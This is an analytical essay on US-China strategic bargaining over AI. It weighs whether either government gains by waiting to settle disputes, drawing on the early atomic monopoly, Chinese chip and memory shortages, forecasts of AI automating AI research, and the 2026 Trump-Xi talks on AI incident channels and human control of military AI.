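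Holloway also stresses that Stalin expected Washington to use the bomb to intimidate him, so he told his diplomats to show no fear, and they became harder to bargain with. But he also took care to avoid war with the United States. The monopoly therefore seems to have helped Washington keep what it had more than it helped change what Moscow already controlled. Other historians give the bomb a larger role. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that it shaped American policy towards Moscow from the start, though evidence that Washington tried to use the bomb as leverage is weaker evidence that it succeeded.

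In terms of the three-period example, the American atomic lead was a peak that the United States could hardly use, and the Soviet Union gained by waiting for it to pass. China is in a stronger position than Stalin was because it already has nuclear weapons. The comparison could still mislead, because AI speeds up AI research, whereas atomic bombs did not help American scientists design better bombs. An AI lead might therefore grow in a way that the atomic lead could not.

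American officials also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, and before American officials had confirmed it, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that American interest in preventive war grew after the test, once officials saw their remaining nuclear advantage as a "wasting asset".

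## How the arrival date of advanced AI changes who gains from time

In the three-period example, the United States gained by waiting if it could use its AI peak and the peak came soon enough. Both conditions depend on when advanced AI arrives. The usual argument is that early arrival favours the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips today, while late arrival favours China, which already has more electricity and factories and would have had time to build its own chip industry.

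### The case for an American win in the 2020s

The best-known version of this argument is *Why America Wins*, which the AI Futures Project wrote to defend *AI 2027* after many readers thought it underestimated China. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

The essay bases its answer on compute. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15 percent and the rest of the world 10 percent, and it expects little change through 2027. It argues that this fivefold advantage is consistent with a lead of only three to six months because the lead depends on the compute in a single project, and American chips are spread over many companies. Google had about 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the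 scenario, Beijing starts pooling its chips in 2026 until one national project has 10 percent of world compute. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, or 1.5 to 2 times as much.

China cannot replace foreign chips quickly because the most advanced ones require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make. According to the essay, China will probably make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if Washington keeps enforcing its export restrictions as loosely as it did in 2025. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s.

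The essay concedes that its case depends on timing. If the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI, comes only in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position. Timing also matters for electricity, which the essay does not expect to hold back American data centers by 2027 or 2028.

The essay gives less weight to China's supply of researchers. In the group's model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. The essay concludes that having two to four times as much talent would barely matter. That seems too dismissive, because if each doubling of researchers had the same proportional effect, two to four times as many would make progress roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, which would offset a good part of the American advantage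 in compute. The essay has a stronger case for doubting that China has a talent advantage, since American companies recruit from the whole world.

As of late 2026, the forecast of compute shares looks accurate, though it may have understated the American lead in new chips. The forecast that China would lag by three to six months also falls within the range of current estimates. But the Chinese government has not visibly merged the country's AI companies, and Moonshot, Z.ai and others still release competing models. Since Chinese companies have stayed close without the pooling that was expected to keep them there, something other than compute must be helping them.

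### Chinese chips in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for the American company Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would do as much arithmetic as 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

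Chip quality has fallen as China has come to rely more on its own factories. *Why America Wins* described Huawei's chips as almost as good as the H100, but many of the processors in them reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The new Ascend 950 relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and does about half as much arithmetic as an H100. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist through 2030. SMIC is also slower, taking about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor, compared with about three for similar technology at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware.

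For now, however, the tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year use Chinese HBM. Half use slower memory, which is adequate for some of the work of running a model but poor for the rest.

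Recent news supports this account of the shortage. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that the price of a Huawei Ascend 950DT card had risen 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). At the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed, an Nvidia chip offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Huawei card, and at the new price it offers more than six times as much. The gap is smaller for work that depends on moving data, where the two chips had been about equal per dollar.

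If Huawei relied entirely on Chinese HBM, its output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. That figure probably understates total Chinese production, because it excludes chips with slower memory and chips from other Chinese designers, which Epoch AI expects to take about a third of the country's main HBM supply by then. But even if Huawei also used ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

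In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be half to four-fifths of the compute Nvidia produces now, but about a seventh of what Nvidia would produce in 2028. This supports the forecast of significant Chinese production in the early 2030s, but not of production equal to Nvidia's. China's relative position in new chips may be weakest around 2027 or 2028, after the foreign memory runs out and before its own factories have expanded.

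Huawei is trying to speed up its chip development. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan. Finishing the design sooner does not remove the memory shortage, though, and Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Huawei's weak processors will limit its output almost as much as memory does. Huawei mainly plans to improve its processors by stacking layers of circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

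### Electricity and borrowed methods

Electricity is a bigger problem for American data centers than *Why America Wins* predicted. Rob Gramlich, a power-grid consultant, told Fortune (2026) that the American power industry was out of practice at building after about 25 years of little growth in demand. Data centers account for only about half of the new demand, so they compete for power with factories, electric cars and heating. Developers have scheduled more than 25 gigawatts of data centers for 2027 but are building less than 10, according to TechSpot, which describes weak grids as a central bottleneck, alongside a shortage of hardware.

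These shortages have slowed growth without stopping it. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that developers had brought a record of nearly six gigawatts online in 2025 and were on course to exceed it in 2026. Developers with early contracts for power and equipment were still adding capacity quickly. China, however, is clearly short of chips. If connecting American data centers took a year longer, the United States would lose part of its lead, but China would lack the chips to use much of its spare electricity for AI. In the 2030s, with more Chinese chips available, the United States would lose more from the same delay.

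Chinese companies also need less compute than a comparison of chip holdings suggests, because they can copy their rivals' methods. *Why America Wins* argues that algorithmic secrets leak through published papers, conversations with rival models, staff who change jobs, and espionage. Such copying probably explains much of how Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with so few chips.

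Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that training compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress. It also illustrates how much the later stages of training matter with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

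A training run of 10²⁶ operations is within China's reach. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, about 32,000 H100s can finish the run in three months, and Huawei makes chips with 27 times that much compute in a year. Getting Huawei's chips to work together is harder. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

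An American advantage in chips does not keep China from training a good model once it knows how. The advantage matters more for discovering the method, which takes many experiments, and for running the finished model for millions of users. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If the two countries' companies keep learning from each other, China can get much of the benefit of American experiments a few months later.

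### China's "fast follow" strategy

A country in that position might reasonably choose to stay second in models. Scott Alexander describes such a plan in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He divides the competition into compute, models and applications. In his account, China expects to need ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it will accept models one to two years behind the American ones, using smuggled chips and stolen methods to keep the gap from growing to four or five years. Meanwhile, it will use its models in factories, robots, drones and missile targeting.

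The plan, known as "fast follow", fits Jeffrey Ding's finding that the countries that adopted earlier technologies most widely benefited most from them. It also uses China's strengths in manufacturing. So far China has done better than the plan requires, since its models are months rather than years behind.

Alexander bases his description mostly on personal conversations, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing has decided. He also points out that the plan's main weakness is that a lead in robots and drones may count for little if American models reach superintelligence while Chinese ones are still a year away. He infers that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would not be so relaxed about a gap of one or two years.

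In terms of the three-period example, fast follow is a bet that the American AI peak will come late or be unusable. While China waits, its economic weight grows and its chip industry has time to mature. If the peak comes early and the United States can use it, China will have the fewest chips during the most dangerous years.

### When AI does the research

The dominance doctrine depends on a lead that grows once AI systems do most AI research. China could still be only a few months behind then, but AI might advance much more in a few months than it does now.

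Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months in both countries and China is six months behind. American software is then always twice as efficient as Chinese software. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After a little over 11 months, the United States has completed four doublings. China, still six months behind, has not finished its first, so American software is more than eight times as efficient.

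Whether progress speeds up like this depends on a quantity researchers call r. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is 2, doubling research inputs doubles efficiency twice. Once AI does the research, more efficient software lets the same chips do more research, which makes the software more efficient still. If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows because good ideas become harder to find faster than AI's research capacity grows.

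Estimates of r from past data may be too high. Some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and companies have run larger ones every year, so part of what looks like better algorithms comes from having more chips. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers in which a company could measure a gain of about 3 times when the gain at constant compute is only 2.5 times. He expects the error to be small in practice, but says companies would have to publish more data to settle the question.

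The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The statistical margin is 1.5 to 2.8 times, and other ways of estimating test difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI.

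Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on the company's index and now gain about 29, so a four-month lead now equals almost 10 points instead of 5.

This does not yet show that leads compound. The report covers one company over one year, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The removal suggests that Anthropic thinks it has secrets worth protecting, and keeping them secret would slow China's copying. AI could also cause an acceleration when r is below 1, since the first automated researchers would add to the human ones even if ideas were getting harder to find.

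Faster work on one part of research may do little for the whole. Thomas Kwa of METR has estimated how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. According to a discussion of that estimate, if writing code takes half of their time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double their output. Radar Digital reports a similar disappointment at OpenAI, where METR estimates that the first stage of training has been improving four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as in previous years, without a comparable acceleration in what the models can do.

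If compounding does occur, China has two ways to limit the damage. The first is to reach the same stage soon afterwards. In the example with ever-shorter doublings, the American lead becomes enormous, but this peak lasts only a few months because progress eventually runs into physical limits and China reaches the same limits six months later. The second is to steal the technology. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if an American company soon trained an AI system that outperforms human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

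But China would need chips to run a stolen model. With a seventh of the United States' compute, it could run about a seventh as many automated researchers and test fewer of their ideas. Automation therefore makes compute, where the United States leads, more valuable and China's large supply of human researchers less valuable.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts have moved sharply towards early arrival. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if those researchers were the world's best. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

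They started from METR's findings. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup below 4 percent. They then extended several trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of these simple methods gave arrival dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speedup, gave February 2027.

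The group's forecasts have moved a lot, which is a reason for caution. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August. Every author then moved their date for the harder milestone to 2027 in response to a single report on one company. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they confirm one another less than their number suggests.

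Other forecasters agree about the direction. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation from the same METR report implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that a plan is bad if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027.

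If these forecasts are right, AI will take over AI research in the years when China's supply of new chips is weakest. This early case in *Why America Wins* is now more likely than it seemed when the essay appeared. Arrival around 2035 looks much less likely, but companies or governments could still delay AI until then by deliberately slowing its development.

### How long a delay helps whom

The table shows which government would gain by delaying a binding settlement instead of signing one on present terms. Early arrival means AI takes over AI research by 2028, and late arrival means it does so in the mid-2030s. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above and assume that neither country attacks the other during the delay.

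| Delay from late 2026 | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| One year | United States, if both expect its AI lead to become usable | Neither clearly |
| Five years | United States if it can use its lead by then, otherwise China | China |
| Ten years | China, unless the American lead has become permanent | China, unless tight controls still hold back its chips |

Late arrival hurts the American position. The United States has to wait longer for its peak, and the peak will probably be lower because China will have more chips by then. In the three-period example, a settlement today was worth 5.5 to the United States. With one-year periods and a peak ten years away, waiting is worth 5.7 if the United States would then get 70 percent of the good, but only about 5.3 if it would get 60 percent.

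The hardest case to judge is one in which advanced AI arrives early but its physical results take about five more years. If an AI system takes over research in 2027, factories will still have to build any new weapons. If that takes four or five years, US military power would peak around 2031 or 2032, when China may be making large numbers of its own chips and will still have the larger industrial base. Early arrival clearly favours the United States only if the physical results also come early, or if the lead is useful without them, as it may be in hacking.

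## Whether both governments can gain by waiting

According to the bargaining theory, any given delay usually helps one government and hurts the other. Yet American and Chinese leaders have both talked as if waiting favored their own country. They can both be right only under special conditions, and most of those conditions give them as much reason to sign a deal now as to wait.

### Why one side's gain is usually the other's loss

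Suppose the disputed good is worth T in total, and the two governments forecast the same future and discount it at the same rate. A settlement today would give the United States S and China T − S. If they wait, the United States gets W and China gets T − W. The United States therefore gains W − S by waiting and China gains S − W. These amounts add up to zero, so one government can gain by waiting only if the other loses. In the three-period example, the United States lost the 0.9 that China gained by waiting out an unusable AI peak.

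If the unsettled rivalry also wastes an amount K, for example through arms spending or lost trade, the two governments' gains from waiting add up to −K. Both can then lose by waiting, but they still cannot both gain.

The United States may be gaining in AI and China in output. But if AI and output are only means of obtaining the same good, all that matters is the share of that good each country can expect at the later date. A favourable trend on each side is then no reason for both governments to wait.

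As in the three-period example, the two governments could sign a settlement today that gives each what it expects to get later. If both put it off, either one of the assumptions is wrong or something is preventing them from signing.

### Different forecasts

Both governments can expect to gain from waiting if they disagree about the future, for instance about whether an American AI peak would be usable. Well-informed governments should find it hard to keep disagreeing. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. If Washington sees that Beijing is also happy to wait, it should suspect that Beijing knows something Washington does not. But governments hide much of what they know about their AI, and they start from different assumptions about how much AI matters, so the disagreement could last for years.

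### Different time horizons

Two governments with the same forecast may value it differently because one cares mostly about the next few years and the other about later decades. The political scientist David Edelstein built a theory on this difference in *Over the Horizon* (2017). A rising power has reason to be patient. The leaders of an established power often have more urgent problems, and they cannot know whether the newcomer will ever become a threat. So they take the immediate benefits of cooperation, such as trade, and leave the long-term danger to their successors. Cooperation tends to break down once they start to worry about the long term. One of Edelstein's cases is Britain's acceptance of American power in the late nineteenth century. American trade with China from the 1990s to the mid-2010s looks similar.

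Different time horizons can make both sides willing to wait when trends cross, although Edelstein writes about a single rising power. The American shares in the three-period example were 0.55 at first, 0.70 at the AI peak and 0.45 from then on. If the two governments divide each period's benefit in those proportions, instead of fixing the first division permanently, the United States gains 0.15 once, at the peak, and loses 0.10 in every later period. It gains overall only if its discount factor is below 0.6, and China gains overall only if its own is above 0.6. An impatient American government and a patient Chinese one would therefore both prefer waiting to a permanent division at the start.

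If a period lasts four years, a discount factor of 0.6 means valuing each year about 12 percent less than the one before. That discount is steep for a country, but not for a president who leaves office in January 2029. Xi Jinping has had no term limit since 2018, but he is 73.

Even so, instead of waiting, the two governments could sign a schedule now that gives the United States more at first and China more later. The schedule would need little enforcement as long as each division matched the balance of power at the time, although the United States might be tempted to force permanent terms when its power peaked.

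### A growing total

Economic growth can leave both governments with more after a delay, but it is not a reason to wait if it would have happened anyway. Suppose the total to be divided grows from 10 to 15 over some years while the American share falls from 55 to 45 percent. The United States goes from 5.5 to 6.75 and China from 4.5 to 8.25. If the United States had instead signed an agreement at the start for 55 percent of whatever there was to divide, it would now have 8.25.

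Growth in the total is a reason to wait only if a settlement today would prevent it. A treaty that froze AI development might keep the total at 10, and then the United States would do better by waiting, even with a smaller share. But the United States would be objecting only to the freeze, and both sides would prefer a settlement that let the total grow.

Waiting can also make a better agreement possible. Suppose neither government can yet inspect the other's data centers, so a deal signed today would preserve only 8 of the 10 available because the two sides would spend the other 2 guarding against cheating. If inspectors had reliable methods a few years later, a deal could preserve all 10. With the same fall in its share, from 55 to 45 percent, the United States would get 4.4 by signing today and 4.5 by waiting. China would get 3.6 by signing today and 5.5 by waiting. Without discounting,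 both gain by waiting, but the American gain is only 0.1 and disappears if a deal today could preserve more than about 8.2. If AI causes serious accidents in the meantime, the total shrinks and both may lose by waiting.

### Two issues that the governments value differently

The crossed trends in AI and economic weight most directly give both governments a reason to wait when they disagree over more than one issue. Suppose the United States and China have two sets of disputes. One concerns AI, such as who sets the rules for frontier models and who can buy which chips. The other concerns regional and trade issues, such as Taiwan, the South China Sea and tariffs. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the United States puts a weight of 0.7 on AI and 0.3 on regional and trade issues, and China does the reverse.

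Each country now holds half of each issue, which is worth 0.50 to it. Later, each will hold 0.7 of the issue it cares about more and 0.3 of the other. That is worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 to each, so both gain 0.08 by waiting.

| Division | American share of AI issues | American share of regional and trade issues | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
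| After waiting | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Partial exchange signed today | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Full exchange signed today | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

But two governments that are both content to wait for this reason could agree to the later division today and benefit from it at once. Each time China gives up 0.1 of the AI issues for 0.1 of the regional and trade issues, both governments gain 0.04. Waiting leads to an exchange of 0.2, which gains each of them 0.08, while a full exchange of 0.5 would gain each 0.20 and raise both values to 0.70. If waiting takes five years, each government forgoes 0.08 a year compared with making the smaller exchange now, or 0.20 a year compared with making the full one.

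China gains by waiting in this example only if it gives AI less than half the weight. If it put 0.7 on AI, as the United States does, the later division would be worth 0.58 to the United States and 0.42 to China, and one side's gain would again be the other's loss. It is not obvious that China cares so much less about AI than about its region, especially if it expects AI to decide future wars.

The two sets of issues also have to be separate. If better AI helped the US navy and US allies resist Chinese pressure, China might gain less ground in the region than it expects. If China gets 0.3 of the AI issues, it needs at least 0.59 of the regional and trade issues to be better off than it is now.

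The same connection makes the trade hard to carry out. If China gave way on AI in return for concessions in Asia, the United States might later use its AI to take those concessions back. Washington also cannot simply hand over Taiwan, because Taiwan's people and government would resist, and so would many members of Congress. Smaller exchanges are easier. In 2025, China eased its restrictions on rare earths, and the United States eased tariffs and export rules in return.

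### Confidence in both capitals

In January 2021 Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the congressional commission on China that leaders in both countries seemed to think time was on their side. In *Diverging Perspectives on U.S.-China Relations*, Cooper (2021) quoted Xi's remark that "time and momentum are on our side" and Joe Biden's that China "is not competition for us". Many Chinese officials and experts believed the United States was in unavoidable decline, divided at home and less engaged abroad. Some American experts pointed to China's slowing growth, falling birth rate and growing list of foreign opponents. Each side expected the other to weaken because of its own problems, provided the two avoided a conflict in the meantime.

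The two governments mostly disagreed about forecasts. Both were talking about overall power, where they could not both gain on each other, rather than separate goals that each valued differently. Leaders seldom say publicly that their country is declining, so confident speeches are weak evidence of what they believe in private. Cooper noted that people in other countries were less impressed. In one survey, about half of European and Asian thought leaders expected both the United States and China to lose influence.

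Cooper saw one possible benefit in this shared confidence, a lower risk of conflict in the short term. This fits the bargaining theory, in which a government has a preventive motive only if it expects to be weaker later. But the benefit lasts only as long as the confidence does, and Cooper observed that declining powers often fail to see the trend until a shock makes them adjust. A government that has been content to wait could then suddenly realise that it is the declining state and has given up years in which it could have obtained better terms.

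Brookings' *How does national confidence inform US-China relations?*, a review of about 75 years of the relationship, offers some support. It finds that relations work best when both countries feel secure about their future, and are most likely to deteriorate sharply when both are pessimistic. It counts two such pessimistic periods, the early 1950s and the years since 2016. But Cooper found confidence in both capitals in the middle of the second period. The difference is partly one of subject, since Brookings looks at the national mood and Cooper at what leaders expect of their rival. Still, if the same years can count as confident or pessimistic, the pattern does little to help predict when relations will worsen. It is also weak because it rests on only two cases. Brookings treats Richard Nixon's opening to China, which came when both countries were in turmoil, as an exception.

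Cooper also advised Washington to avoid "grand bargains" with Beijing. He thought such deals sounded good but seldom achieved what they promised, as with the trade agreement of 2020, and that progress on one subject should not depend on agreement about another. In the two-issue example, this advice would rule out the exchange that raises both sides from 0.50 to 0.70. The advice may still be right if neither side would carry out its half of the exchange.

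### What Washington says about its lead

American officials now talk about time mainly in connection with AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up, and the heads of other companies agreed. President Trump disagreed, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

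In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI, and that he did not think the two countries would be having such talks if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He expected to base the rules on American practices and values and then spread them to the rest of the world.

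Bessent treats the AI lead as a source of bargaining power, but his remarks do not imply that the United States would gain by waiting. That depends on whether the lead will grow. If it is already at its peak, Washington should use it now. Trump has argued that slowing down would help China catch up, which suggests that he considers the lead easy to lose. *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026) describes an August strategy that also warns of losing the technological advantage to China. Officials sound more relaxed about chips. In November Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own.

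The broader strategy documents express more confidence in growth than in a widening lead. In a passage quoted by The Daily Signal, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) says the American economy should grow from 30 trillion dollars in 2025 to 40 trillion in the 2030s if the country stays on a growth path and keeps a mutually beneficial economic relationship with Beijing. This forecast covers only the size of the American economy, and China's could be growing faster.

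The AI company Anthropic makes the clearest American case for waiting in *2028* (2026), published in May. The paper compares two scenarios. In the first, the United States and its allies close the gaps in their chip controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, and spread American AI around the world. By 2028 their best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. In the second, the gaps in the controls remain and Chinese models are a few months behind. But China puts AI to use faster than the United States does, sells it cheaply abroad, and shifts the balance of power in its favour.

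Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. In its first scenario, the lead also gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic competition. In bargaining terms, this means the United States should increase its bargaining power before settling. But Anthropic does not expect waiting alone to increase that power. It describes 2026 as a possible breakaway year and warns that the opportunity to secure the lead may not last long.

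The plan has two weak points. It depends on the American lead growing well beyond current estimates of two to ten months, and so far the growing American advantage in chips has not widened the lead. It also depends on Beijing conceding more to a country two years ahead than to one half a year ahead. If Beijing thought the lead would fade, or that Washington could not use it, Beijing could wait, as Stalin did when only the United States had atomic bombs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though this does not make its argument wrong.

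Amodei's later call for a slowdown shows another use for a lead. A country two years ahead could spend some of that time on safety and stay ahead, but this would use up the advantage that was supposed to bring it better terms.

### Beijing's longer horizon

Xi's line about time and momentum dates from January 2021, before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and before ChatGPT, so it does not show what he thinks about the AI race. A more recent official plan, the State Council's "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and for a fully "intelligent" economy by 2035. These dates fit a government that expects its advantage to come from using AI over a decade or more, but a government that did not expect to overtake anyone would also want its factories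 to use AI.

Li Cheng, a scholar of Chinese politics at the University of Hong Kong, and two co-authors make a more explicit argument. They compared the two countries in energy, chips, AI infrastructure, models and applications, as Chow (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* in June. They put the United States ahead in chips and infrastructure and China ahead in energy and applications. They also judged that the United States had the best models, but that its lead was shrinking to "a manageable range". They concluded that the American "moat" would delay competitors in the short term and that China could dismantle it within 10 to 20 years. They expect cheap open-source models to help by making AI easier to adopt across the economy.

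Li's forecast and Anthropic's hopes for 2028 are compatible, because the American lead could grow for two years and still be gone by 2040. Washington and Beijing might both be content to wait, even with the same forecast, if Washington cared mostly about the next few years and Beijing about the 2040s. But they could not both be content if the United States could use a lead in 2028 to secure permanent terms, because China would then never reach the period in which it expects to gain. Li is an academic, and his paper is not evidence that Beijing has adopted this view.

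China may also want to wait because it is weak. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce and gain more time and room for manoeuvre. Because of economic problems at home, Beijing was trying to head off new tariffs and export controls. A government that expects to be much stronger in ten years would probably act the same way for now as one trying to get through a bad year.

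### What the 2026 talks produced

The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. In May their delegations discussed how to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. In September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, the United States proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). The two sides also held an AI dialogue that month, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

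After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for incidents. They did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also used different names for the dialogue. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working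 groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted the two countries to use the next round to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese government's account, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military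 AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. It is broader but vaguer than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The table lists the position after Shenzhen.

| Subject | Agreed | Put off or left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A direct channel for alerts | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
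| AI risks | A regular dialogue | Any limit on developing or releasing models |
| Military AI | Human involvement in major decisions, according to Bessent | How to apply it or check it |
| Advanced chips | Nothing | The dispute over American export restrictions |
| Trade | A framework for tariff cuts on about 30 billion dollars of imports from each country, and a truce until 10 January 2027 | The final tariff cuts and what happens when the truce ends |
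| Overall relationship | To draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" | The contents of the plan |

The governments left the tariff cuts and the truce for a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions.

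### Is this strategic waiting?

If strategy explained the delays, each government would try to settle the issues on which it is losing ground and put off those on which it is gaining. The talks on AI fit this pattern fairly well. Xi asked for safeguards while China was behind, and Trump, whose country was ahead, warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a country that is behind would welcome limits on the one ahead whatever it expected in the long run, and "human control" is too vague a demand to constrain China much. It was also the United States that proposed the incident channel, although reporting incidents does not shrink its lead.

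The two governments' positions on Taiwan are harder to interpret. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. A government that expects to gain by waiting might ask for that. But if China is gaining in its region, one would expect Washington to be pressing for an early settlement on Taiwan, and it is not. According to Xinhua, Trump said only that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

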